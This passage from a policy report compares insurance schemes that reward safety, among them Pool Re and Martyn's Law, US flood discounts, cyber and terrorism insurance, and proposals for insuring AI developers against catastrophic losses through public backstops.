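While Pool Re was changing its prices, Parliament made some security precautions compulsory. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 became law on 3 April 2025. It is widely known as Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people killed in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. His mother, Figen Murray, campaigned for the Act.

The Act applies to places that the public uses, such as shops, restaurants, theatres, sports grounds, hotels and hospitals. Its duties depend on how many people, including staff, might reasonably be expected there at the same time.

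- A place that expects 200 to 799 people must tell the regulator that it exists and have procedures for an attack. Staff need to know how to evacuate people, bring them inside, lock the building and pass on information.
- A place that expects 800 or more must do all this and also take measures to make an attack less likely to succeed or to hurt people, such as monitoring the site or controlling who comes in. It must record its procedures and measures in a document for the regulator, and an organisation must put a senior person in charge.

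Larger ticketed events have similar duties, while schools and places of worship have only the lighter duties, whatever their size. Each duty applies only as far as is reasonably practicable, so a village hall does not have to do as much as an arena.

The regulator is the Security Industry Authority, which already licenses security guards and door staff. It will be able to inspect premises, order improvements and impose fines. The maximum fine is £10,000 for smaller premises and, for larger ones, £18m or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

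None of these duties is in force yet. The government promised at least two years to prepare, so the duties should not start before April 2027. In April 2026 the Home Office published nine chapters of guidance. According to Sims, organisations should be able to comply without buying specialist services.

The Act would affect Ferriby's properties in different ways.

| Ferriby site | Most people expected at once | Duties under the Act |
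|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street flagship | 900 | Procedures and protective measures |
| Large shop in Leeds | 250 | Procedures |
| Typical shop | 60 | None |
| Warehouse | 300 staff | None, because the Act does not cover warehouses |

The Act covers many places that the VSAT credit could not reach. An independent restaurant with 220 seats has to comply even if it has no terrorism insurance and its property is worth £1m, far below VSAT's threshold. The owner also has a much stronger reason to act, because the maximum fine for even a small venue is almost nine times what the credit was worth in a year on £100m of property at the average rate.

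But the Act is meant to protect people, and Pool Re mainly insures buildings. The Act places no duties on Ferriby's warehouses, which might hold a large share of its stock. For buildings like these, the insurance price is still the main financial reason to improve security beyond what the owner would do anyway.

The Act also changes what a discount could usefully reward. Once the Leeds shop must have a lockdown procedure, paying Ferriby to write one would waste money. A discount could still encourage Ferriby to do more than the law requires, such as fitting blast-resistant glass or protecting the warehouses.

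Gray said that if the security industry created a recognised rating for compliance with the Act, with grades up to "excellent", he could see underwriters including it in their scoring. He expected this to influence some decisions and encourage improvements without fundamentally changing the market. No such rating existed at the time, and he did not suggest how large the price difference might be.

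## What other insurance schemes show about rewarding safety

Terrorist attacks in Britain are too rare to show whether Pool Re's discount reduced losses. Floods in the United States are common, and since 1990 the federal government has charged less for flood insurance in communities that protect themselves. Researchers have had about 2.5 million claims to study but still disagree about how much the discount scheme helps.

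### How American towns earn a discount

Standard American home insurance does not cover floods, so the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the National Flood Insurance Program. The program insures property only in towns, cities and counties that have adopted minimum rules for building in flood-prone areas. If a town joins the voluntary Community Rating System and goes beyond the minimum, its residents pay lower premiums.

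FEMA's *Community Rating System* web page lists 19 activities that earn points, in four groups covering public information, mapping and regulations, flood damage reduction, and warning and response. Every 500 points takes another 5% off premiums, up to 45% for a town with at least 4,500 points. Kissimmee, Florida, had 2,659 points at its latest review. According to ClickOrlando's *Kissimmee upgrades flood insurance rating unlocking bigger discounts for residents* (2026), this score moved the city from Class 7 to Class 5 and raised its residents' discount from 15% to 25%.

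FEMA's *Community Rating System Discount Guide* (2023) works through the premium of an imaginary homeowner in a Class 4 town. The full price is $3,057, of which $193 covers fixed costs that earn no discount. The owner has raised machinery above flood level or fitted openings that let water drain out, which takes 5% off the remaining $2,864, saving $143. The town's class then takes 30% off what is left, saving another $816. The town's efforts therefore save the owner almost six times as much as the owner's own do.

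Many owners have to wait for the reward because federal law limits how fast premiums can rise, and theirs have not yet reached the full price. In another of FEMA's examples, a town improves from Class 4 to Class 2 in the third year. A homeowner whose premium is still rising saves nothing that year or the next, then $133 in the fifth year and $321 in the sixth. If the town instead drops to Class 6, the owner pays $234 more at the next renewal.

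According to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Community Rating System* page, towns recertify each year, and FEMA's contractor visits every fifth year to confirm that they still run the programmes that earned their class. Pool Re's VSAT certificate lasted three years and apparently involved no visit.

The checks depend on funding. In March 2026 FEMA cancelled the contract for them, and the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *NFIP Code Blue* reported that recertifications, visits and upgrades were all on hold. Lake County in Florida was about to move from a 15% discount to 20%, and its commissioners wrote to members of Congress asking them to restore the funding, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lake County appeals to lawmakers regarding flood insurance premium discounts*. In June FEMA gave the same contractor $11.2m to keep essential services going for one year while the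 work moves to government staff, according to the contracts database HigherGov (2026).

### Whether towns in the scheme lose less

The most favourable study is by Highfield and Brody (2017), who matched towns in the scheme with similar towns outside it. Members' flood claims were 41.6% lower on average, according to the abstract in InsuranceNewsNet's *Studies from Texas A&M University Update Current Data on Disaster Risk Reduction*.

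Gourevitch and Pinter (2022) found a smaller effect in 22 years of data on every town in the flood programme. Claims in Class 7 towns were 18% lower than in towns outside the scheme, and their discount was 15%. The two percentages were also close in other classes. The final version of the study, *Federal incentives for community-level climate adaptation* (Gourevitch and Pinter, 2023), estimated that the scheme prevented $11.4bn of damage between 1998 and 2020 and gave $12.1bn in discounts. The comparison leaves out what towns spent on the measures and any damage the measures prevented at uninsured homes.

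Most of the benefit came in a few years. In the earlier analysis, the discounts cost more than the scheme saved in all but five years, which included the hurricane years of 2005, 2012 and 2017. In a study that happened to leave those years out, the scheme would probably have looked like a waste of money, even with far more claims to work with than Pool Re will ever have.

Other researchers have found weaker evidence that the scheme reduces damage. Gourevitch and Pinter cite a 2020 study of Mississippi and Alabama by Frimpong and colleagues, who found that it reduced damage by about 6% in Class 5 towns and had no effect in Classes 6 to 9. Most towns in the scheme are in the lower classes. *Assessing community flood adaptation capacity to reduce flood losses* (Cano Pecharroman, 2023) compared towns' losses before and after joining with losses in similar towns that did not join, and found mixed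 evidence that the scheme reduced them.

In *Exposing Disparities in Flood Adaptation for Equitable Future Interventions*, also from 2023, Cano Pecharroman and Hahn used a machine-learning model to predict what each type of town would have claimed inside and outside the scheme. They concluded that the scheme saves $5,000 to $15,000 per policy. Those savings include $9,780 per policy that they added because towns in the scheme teach residents how to claim, which raises payouts without any extra flooding. The correction is sensible in principle, but without it the range would run from about $4,800 more in claims per policy to about $5,200 less.

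The timing of membership can also make the scheme look more effective than it is. *After Floods, Communities Invest in Resilience Measures. But Is It Enough?* (2024), a summary of research by the Washington institute Resources for the Future, reports that towns are more likely to join after a flood. Suppose a town usually has $1m of claims a year, suffers a $5m flood and then joins. If its claims return to $1m the next year, they have fallen by 80%, even though the scheme had no effect. Comparing towns over many years reduces this error but may not remove it.

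In the better-protected towns, the scheme probably reduces claims by roughly the same percentage as the discount. In the other towns, it may reduce them very little.

### What earns points and what prevents damage

The studies agree more on which measures matter. Gourevitch and Pinter found that claims were 20% to 30% lower in towns that bought out floodplain buildings or protected them, for example by raising them. Many of the other activities had no detectable effect, and some seemed to increase claims. Claims can rise even when an activity succeeds, since a town that persuades more people to buy insurance will have more insured losses.

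*The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (Cano-Pecharroman and Hahn, 2026) estimates that levees saved up to $20,000 per policyholder in large urban areas. It estimates that advising owners individually on protecting their property saved tens of thousands of dollars. General information, such as web pages and library material, had only a small effect, although 90% of the towns provided it.

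The result for advice supports the idea that VSAT's recommendations could have mattered more than its discount, though VSAT's automated report may have been more like a leaflet than a conversation with an expert. The estimated saving also seems too large. The same researchers had earlier estimated that the whole scheme saved $5,000 to $15,000 per policy, and one activity is unlikely to save several times as much in most towns.

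Their findings on open land show how a points system can waste money. Towns earned an average of 472 points for keeping flood-prone land undeveloped, almost enough for another 5% off every premium, but doing so had no measurable effect in large urban areas. The researchers suggest the land was already absorbing floodwater before the towns protected it, in which case the discount paid for something that would have happened anyway.

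The two research teams disagree about buyouts. Cano-Pecharroman and Hahn found that buyouts did not reduce losses in large urban areas. This may be partly because a demolished house disappears from the claims data, so the town prevents damage to that house without changing the average claim among the remaining houses.

FEMA has been considering a redesign of the scheme. In its 2024 *Tribal CRS Redesign Framing Paper*, the agency asked what would happen if it gave discounts only for activities that reduce future flood risk.

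### Which towns join, and who pays

About 1,500 towns take part, or 7% of those in the flood programme, but they hold more than 70% of its policies, according to FEMA's *Community Rating System* (2024) factsheet. Gourevitch and Pinter found that participating towns are on average larger, richer and better educated than the others.

Paperwork is one reason. Jon Nelson, a Brown University researcher who interviewed local officials in Rhode Island, found that a town's planning staff mattered most in whether it took part. In Scientific American's *Cities ‘Game’ Federal Program Meant to Reduce Flood Risk*, he said a town has to be big or rich to participate. The discounts did not persuade planners to join, and residents did not know about the discounts, so they did not ask for them. Nelson concluded that the scheme mostly rewarded towns for what they had already done.

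Some of his interviewees did use the discount to change decisions. They could turn down a developer by pointing out that building on the floodplain would cost every insured resident money. The risk of losing a discount may be a stronger argument in a planning meeting than the chance of gaining one.

The discounts are usually small. Most towns in the scheme earn 5% to 15%, and few earn 25% or more, according to Resources for the Future. After a flood, the towns with the most staff and money gained about three times as many points as those with the least, so the reward did least for the towns that found it hardest to arrange protection.

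FEMA recovers the cost of the discounts by raising every premium in a state by the average discount percentage there, as Woodwell Climate Research Center's *The insurance industry isn’t built to keep up with rising floods* explains. If the average is 10%, an owner whose premium would have been $1,000 pays $1,100 in a town outside the scheme and $880 in a town with a 20% discount. The increase strengthens the incentive to join but penalises towns that cannot manage the paperwork.

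The transfer raises or lowers income by no more than 0.3% for 95% of households, according to *The distributional impact of FEMA’s Community Rating System* (2024). In the Environmental Defense Fund's *FEMA’s Community Rating System is Crucial in Mitigating Flood Damages* (2023), Pinter objected that FEMA collects twice, through the higher premiums and through lower claims, and called this "effectively double-billing".

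Gourevitch and Pinter also point out that cheaper insurance makes it cheaper to live on a floodplain, and so may encourage more building there. They suggest paying the reward to local governments, on the condition that they spend it on flood protection. That would also give the money to the people who decide whether to build a levee.

### Australia's cyclone pool

Australia's scheme is closer in form to Pool Re. The government set up a cyclone reinsurance pool in 2022 to make insurance more affordable in northern Australia. The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), a public body, runs both this pool and the national terrorism pool. Insurers transfer the cyclone risk in their home and small business policies to the pool, which charges them less for buildings strengthened against wind. As with Pool Re's credit, the insurer receives the saving first. The competition regulator monitors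 what insurers charge their customers.

An insurance pool designed to make cover cheaper also reduces how much policyholders save by making their property safer. Suppose cyclone cover for a house would cost A$6,000 a year at a price that fully reflects the risk, and a stronger roof would cut the expected loss by 30%. At that price, the owner would save A$1,800 a year and recover the cost of a A$15,000 roof in a little over eight years. If the pool halves the price, the saving falls to A$900 a year and recovering the cost takes almost 17 years.

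Paula Jarzabkowski, Wendy Pham and Katie Meissner of the University of Queensland examine this kind of trade-off in a report that ARPC introduced in July (*New report examines the future of disaster insurance*, 2026). They compare prices that follow risk with prices that spread the cost, and look for better ways to connect insurance with physical protection. They also consider how governments and private insurers should share losses and how to keep people insured over time. ARPC sponsored and endorsed the report but describes the research as independent.

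### Cyber insurers' questions and conditions

Private cyber insurers have no public pool to reinsure them on fixed terms, so they have more reason to care how secure their customers are. They usually ask about security in a questionnaire, but the answers have not always affected the price. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) studied policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. They found that some insurers charged flat rates and others priced mainly on a company's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers also adjusted the price for particular security controls.

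Claims for ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays, rose sharply around 2020. Many insurers then refused to cover companies that lacked certain basic protections, especially multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. A company without this protection might get no cover at any price, which is a much bigger penalty than losing a 10% discount.

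An insurer can also use a false answer to avoid paying a claim. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, which had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication by using it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. The threat of losing all cover gives a company a strong reason to check its answers, though Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

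Cyber insurers have enough claims to learn which security controls work. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. It found that companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off functions they did not need, were less than a fifth as likely as others to suffer an incident. Multi-factor authentication helped much less, and only when companies used it widely. Careful companies probably take other precautions too, so hardening may not explain the whole difference. An insurer can still use such a result to decide what to ask about.

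MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Insurers lacked good data, and when they competed hard for business they had little reason to make difficult demands. Stricter conditions may therefore last only while losses are high. If claims fall and new insurers enter the market, a company that finds one insurer's demands too expensive can buy from another.

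### A terrorism scheme with no price to discount

Unlike Pool Re, the US terrorism insurance programme does not charge insurers a premium in advance. Congress created it in 2002, after insurers responded to the September 2001 attacks by excluding terrorism from commercial policies. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government shares their losses from a certified attack.

The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes how insurers and the government would split a loss. An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance the programme covers. The government then pays 80% of anything above this, if losses across the industry exceed $200m. Insurers and the government together pay no more than $100bn a year.

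Suppose an insurer with $500m of these premiums faces $300m of claims from an attack, and no other insurer has any losses. It pays the first $100m and a fifth of the remaining $200m, a total of $140m. The government pays the other $160m. Because the industry has paid less than the 2026 threshold of $58.7bn, the Treasury must then recover 140% of that $160m, or $224m, through surcharges on commercial policies.

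None of these rules depends on how well anyone protects a building. The surcharge applies even to policyholders who did not buy terrorism cover. The government cannot give careful owners a discount, because it collects nothing before an attack.

Insurers could give a discount themselves, and they have more of their own money at stake than Pool Re's members do. The $58.7bn threshold is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over three years, while Pool Re's members bear at most £536m between them. But terrorism cover has accounted for only 1% to 2% of premiums in the relevant types of insurance since 2003, so a discount on it would save customers little. If a landlord pays $100,000 for property insurance and 1.5% of that is for terrorism, a 10% discount on the terrorism part would save $150.

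According to Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, no certified attack has ever triggered the US federal terrorism insurance programme. It therefore has no more loss data than Pool Re. The programme will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The Senate voted in September 2026 to extend it to 2034, but the House had passed a different bill.

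### Discounts compared with conditions of cover

| Scheme | Reward for safety | Who checks | Loss data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool Re's credit | 2.5%, rising to 10% | Police advisers, or apparently nobody outside the company | Almost none |
| Community Rating System | 5% to 45%, usually 5% to 15% | A contractor, with a visit every fifth year | Millions of claims |
| Cyber insurance | Varies, and some insurers refuse cover without basic controls | Mostly the company itself | Many claims, mostly private |
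| US terrorism programme | None | Nobody | No certified attacks |

A percentage discount is worth far more in the flood programme than it was at Pool Re, because flood premiums are higher for the same cover. The programme collects about $4.6bn a year on $1.3tn of cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*. That is about $354,000 per $100m, roughly 30 times Pool Re's average rate in the last year of the tariff. A 10% flood discount on $100m of homes is worth about $35,000, enough to pay for some protective work, while Pool Re's credit on £100m of property was worth £1,145.

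Larger rewards also make checking affordable. Flood discounts averaged about $530m a year between 1998 and 2020, or roughly $350,000 for each of the 1,500 towns in the scheme today. FEMA's one-year contract of $11.2m comes to about $7,500 a town. One set of checks covers thousands of policies in a large town, whereas Pool Re would have had to inspect a separate company for each small discount.

Besides offering discounts, the flood programme requires a town to adopt minimum building rules before anyone there can buy federal flood insurance. By March 2026, 22,745 communities had accepted this condition, about 15 times as many as had joined the discount scheme, though these figures show little about how well they enforced the rules. FEMA can also put a town that neglects its duties on probation, which adds $50 a year to each policy.

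Making safety measures a condition of cover works only if customers badly need the cover and cannot easily buy it elsewhere. Many American homeowners cannot get a mortgage in a high-risk flood zone without flood insurance, so their town has a strong reason to qualify for the federal flood insurance scheme. Pool Re was in a weaker position because specialist insurers had undercut it in the 1990s and most small firms go without terrorism cover anyway. If it had refused to reinsure buildings without barriers, many owners might have dropped the cover and left their buildings as they were.

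Conditions also give companies no reason to exceed the minimum, and a strict one can exclude those that most need help. Discounts can reward further effort, but the flood scheme suggests that they mainly reward places with the staff to apply. For basic controls that are cheap and easy to check, conditions have worked better than discounts. Many companies got Cyber Essentials certification because government contracts required it, and cyber insurers put similar pressure on companies that lacked multi-factor authentication by refusing to cover them.

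## Insurance for AI developers and proposals for a public backstop, to 2026

Cyber insurers could turn careless companies away because they were willing to cover careful ones, but even careful AI developers can buy only a fraction of the insurance needed to cover their worst possible losses.

### What developers can buy

By October 2025 OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal. One of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI was facing. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said insurers broadly lacked enough capacity to cover companies that supply AI models.

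OpenAI therefore considered insuring itself. It could set aside some of its investors' money, which came to about $60bn according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*. It had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Either would help OpenAI pay claims, but no outsider would judge its safety or charge it more for taking risks.

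Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed in its October 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing that insurance had not covered all of a $1.5bn copyright settlement, which it was already using its own money to help pay. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It had also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

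Most of the AI cover that ordinary businesses hold is unintended. A liability policy that never mentions AI will usually still pay for an AI system's mistakes, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reported that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, was silent. The paper's co-authors include staff of insurers, universities and AI developers. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops AI insurance and so stands to gain if the market grows.

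Insurers have started to close the gap by excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, produced clauses that have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. But the change is far from complete. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not address AI and that the market had no clear standard.

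A few specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, either as an addition to another policy or on its own. The standalone policies cover losses such as those from invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, up to a limit of $50m. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest users of AI will need 10 to 100 times as much, which implies limits of between $500m and $5bn.

These policies are mainly for businesses that use AI or build products on it. Insurers least want to cover the developers' own failures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through a programming interface, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. If 1,000 of an insurer's clients each claimed $5m because of the same faulty model, the insurer would owe $5bn. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that start in the underlying model, at least for now.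 A business would then have to bear such a loss itself or seek compensation from the developer.

### Prices that depend on a test

Some AI insurers use safety tests in their pricing. Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* describes basing terms and premiums on measurements of a model's performance, controls and governance. AIUC maintains AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that Trout and colleagues compare with its rivals. To be certified, a company must reach set benchmarks in quarterly third-party evaluations. The better-known ISO 42001 and the US government's AI risk framework set no benchmarks.

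Quarterly tests by outsiders are a much stronger check than VSAT's questionnaire. But AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so it does not assess a developer's work on a new model. AIUC writes the standard and is also helping to build the insurance market that would use it. Three of the report's authors work there, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

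Trout and colleagues set out how test results could enter the price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three adjust it for the system's safeguards, the industry and the chance that many customers claim together. Suppose an airline's chatbot handles a million conversations a year, and testers find that one in 100,000 contains a false promise that costs $2,000 to honour. The expected loss is $20,000. With factors of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for the sector and 1.1 for accumulation, and a 10% margin, the premium is about $29,300. If the airline fixes half the errors, the premium falls by half.

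The formula is a proposal, and it is unclear how large a discount AI insurers now give. Trout and colleagues want AI premiums to vary as much as nuclear premiums, which differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, or cyber premiums, which insurers cut by up to 25% for excellent security. They give no equivalent figure for AI, and neither Armilla nor AIUC appears to have published one. There also seems to be no public example of an AI developer paying a lower premium because its model passed a safety test.

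### Why the proposals involve the state

Insurance works best when losses are random, limited in size and possible to estimate, and when customers can afford the premium. These are among the criteria that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts from earlier work on insurability. An AI system that helped terrorists make a biological weapon could cause a loss that fails most of these criteria. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that larger ones need public money.

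Charging developers for cover can give them a reason to reduce risk, as well as funding compensation. Suppose a developer with $50bn of assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1tn of damage. The expected harm is $1bn a year, but the developer can lose no more than $50bn, so its own expected loss is $50m. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it could not pay in full what a court would order. A safety measure that halved the risk for $200m a year would be worth $500m to the public but only $25m to the developer. If the developer had to pay an annual fee for cover equal to the expected harm, the measure would cut that fee from $1bn to $500m, saving more than it cost.

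### Pricing by expert survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the US government require any developer training a model above a set amount of computing power to join a federal scheme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters too large to insure. It would deal with developers directly, not through insurers, so that developers would feel the price themselves.

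With no disasters to count, the government would ask independent experts, other agencies and the developers how likely each kind of disaster was. It would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents also predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = log (actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

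Suppose 100 experts say whether a disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening in a year. Each predicts that 25 of them will answer yes, but 40 do. With natural logarithms, a yes scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47 and a no scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. In theory, experts can expect to score better by answering honestly, because people tend to take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects more yes answers than the group predicts, and so expects a yes to score well.

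Developers would still want to understate the risk to keep their fees down. Trout's main remedy is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Each developer could then gain by reporting its rivals' risks frankly, because that would raise the rivals' fees. Trout would also fine collusion heavily and make sure most respondents had no stake in the result.

The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, whether or not they are right, so if most experts share a mistake, the price will reflect it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

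It is also unclear how much a careful developer would save. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no incentive to take other precautions. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and the sample survey question is about "an AI trained on compute x", not a particular company's safeguards. Unless the survey covered each developer separately, two companies training models of the same size would pay about the same fee.

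Trout would spend the fees on safety research through a matching rule that favours projects with many backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1m each, the project gets $16m, of which the government adds $12m, whereas the government adds nothing to a single contribution of $4m.

### Layers of private and public money

Under other proposals, as with Pool Re, private insurance would pay before the state does. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers, with an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Safety practices would affect a developer's eligibility, which makes them closer to a condition of cover than to a premium discount, and the eligibility criteria could change with the technology.

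Trout and colleagues take the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, as their model. Insurers cover about the first $500m, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13bn. A $20bn accident would leave about $6.5bn for the government. For AI, the industry's share could come from a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. The government could demand security measures, disclosure or premiums in return for promising to cover larger losses. It could also give insurers summary scores that no private tester could produce, drawn from classified tests of what models can do.

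They are less keen on the US terrorism programme, citing evidence that it has led to moral hazard. But *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, recommends copying the programme's annual data-collection exercise, which combines war-gaming with underwriting. A version for AI would give insurers practice at estimating losses that have never happened.

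*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* applies the popular nuclear model to AI so that victims receive compensation while the technology develops. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends four interventions, including a federal backstop introduced in stages.

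Investors could also provide some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes catastrophe bonds for AI developers, similar to Pool Re's bond. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score in an independent safety index. Of these proposals, this one links price to safety most clearly, but the index does not yet exist and the article does not give the size of the surcharge.

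The proposed sums are modest. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want a further four to six times that for taking on a poorly understood risk. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. Five developers paying $10m each would support $350m to $500m of cover, at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The article treats this as a floor and suggests cover could grow to between $3bn and $5bn. Investors may be wary, since a disaster that wiped out the bonds would probably also make their technology shares fall sharply.

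Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, rely more on the courts. They recommend strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims need not prove negligence, and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. They also recommend larger punitive damages to address uninsurable catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, the lead author, has proposed that courts add these damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe, so that a developer would pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened. Trout objects that courts would struggle to estimate how close a small accident came to being a large one, and that developers might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety.

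The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who pays for a disaster | What triggers payment | Does safety affect the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's federal indemnity | The government, which charges developers fees | Liability for an uninsurable disaster, not precisely defined | Through experts' estimates of risk |
| Stetler's three layers | Insurers, an industry pool, then the government | Liability, with federal money for extreme losses | It affects eligibility |
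| Trout and colleagues' layers | Insurers, a developers' mutual, investors, then the government | Losses that exceed the layer below | Yes, if the mutual prices each member's risk |
| AI Frontiers' catastrophe bonds | Investors | A court award, a measurable event or an industry-wide total | Yes, through a safety index |
| Weil and colleagues' liability reforms | Developers and their insurers | A court award | Left to insurers |

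None of these schemes appears to have become law by December 2026, and none of the AI proposals appears to use Pool Re as a model. Their precedents are mostly American schemes for nuclear power, terrorism, floods and crops. *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024), a proposal on cyber attacks by the non-profit Business Executives for National Security, does cite Pool Re, but for the way it shares losses rather than for its security discount. It describes Pool Re as relying mainly on private insurance at no net cost to taxpayers.

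### Whether insurers would make AI safer

All these schemes depend on somebody being able to tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academics who study insurance and cyber security, doubt that insurers can do this. They base much of their case on cyber insurers' early difficulties.

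Their first concern is a lack of data. Companies do not have to report many AI incidents, and when a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim may never find out. They also expect assessments to be weak. Most insurers lack the staff to examine an AI system, and competition for customers discourages thorough inspections, as it has in cyber insurance. Even a good inspector would have trouble knowing what to ask for, because experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

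Schwarcz and Wolff fear that insurers would then concentrate on reducing their customers' legal liability, which is easier than reducing harm. In cyber insurance, the lawyers whom insurers appoint after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because the other side could use the record in court. That leaves insurers with less evidence about what works. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer compulsory reporting and favour California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which requires large developers to disclose risks and safeguards but caps penalties at $1m even for a major incident.

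Trout (2026) replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a lack of past losses is normal for any new technology and that AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor was. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which turned out to be much more accurate than a government report's estimate of one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implied an incident about every four years, and the government's implied one every 200.

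The nuclear case is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data. It is weaker evidence that they could do so for AI, because a reactor changes little in 30 years, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Trout accepts that this speed is a serious problem. Tests can keep up with new models, but they are better at measuring frequent failures, such as a chatbot's false promises, than a disaster that might happen once in 1,000 years.

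Trout's other argument does not need accurate prices for each developer. If premiums rise with a company's size or use of AI, they still make expansion more expensive, which could slow a race in which every developer fears falling behind. But such a premium gives a careful developer no advantage over a careless one of the same size. It would also have to be large to slow the race. The $10m a year imagined in AI Frontiers would be less than 0.02% of OpenAI's $60bn of investor funds.

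The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Trout also supports compulsory disclosure and worries that insurers will hire lawyers instead of preventing accidents. Trout would address the second problem by making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, which would leave lawyers less to argue about. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in comments to a California advisory group that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since a company that will never have to pay for a harm has little reason to insure against it.

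In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) does not expect the market to produce a good insurer by itself. Large developers would probably set up captive insurers, as Google and Microsoft already have for other risks, and smaller ones would struggle to find cover. Trout recommends a legal requirement to insure against catastrophes only, with a ban on using captives to meet it. This is meant to push the few leading developers into a mutual, which would be independent enough of any single member to inspect it. If they refused, the government could make insurers cover them through a joint company, probably at a higher price.

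## Whether a security discount could work for AI developers

A mutual or joint company that insured the leading AI developers would have to decide whether to charge the careful ones less. Pool Re faced the same decision about building owners in 2015. Some of its experience would be useful to an AI insurer and some would be misleading, and Pool Re has no experience with a few of the questions an AI insurer would face.

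### What the two risks have in common

Terrorist attacks on insured buildings and AI catastrophes are both rare, and either could cost billions. Pool Re raised its security discount from 2.5% to 10% without publishing an estimate of how much good security reduced losses, and there were too few attacks to work one out afterwards. An AI insurer would have the same problem if it waited for claims to show whether its discount worked.

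An insurer of AI developers could learn more from tests than Pool Re can. Pool Re cannot test a shopping centre's security with thousands of real attacks, but testers can send a model 30,000 harmful requests. If none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 such requests would succeed. Such a figure is much less useful for estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because testers can only try the routes to disaster that they have thought of.

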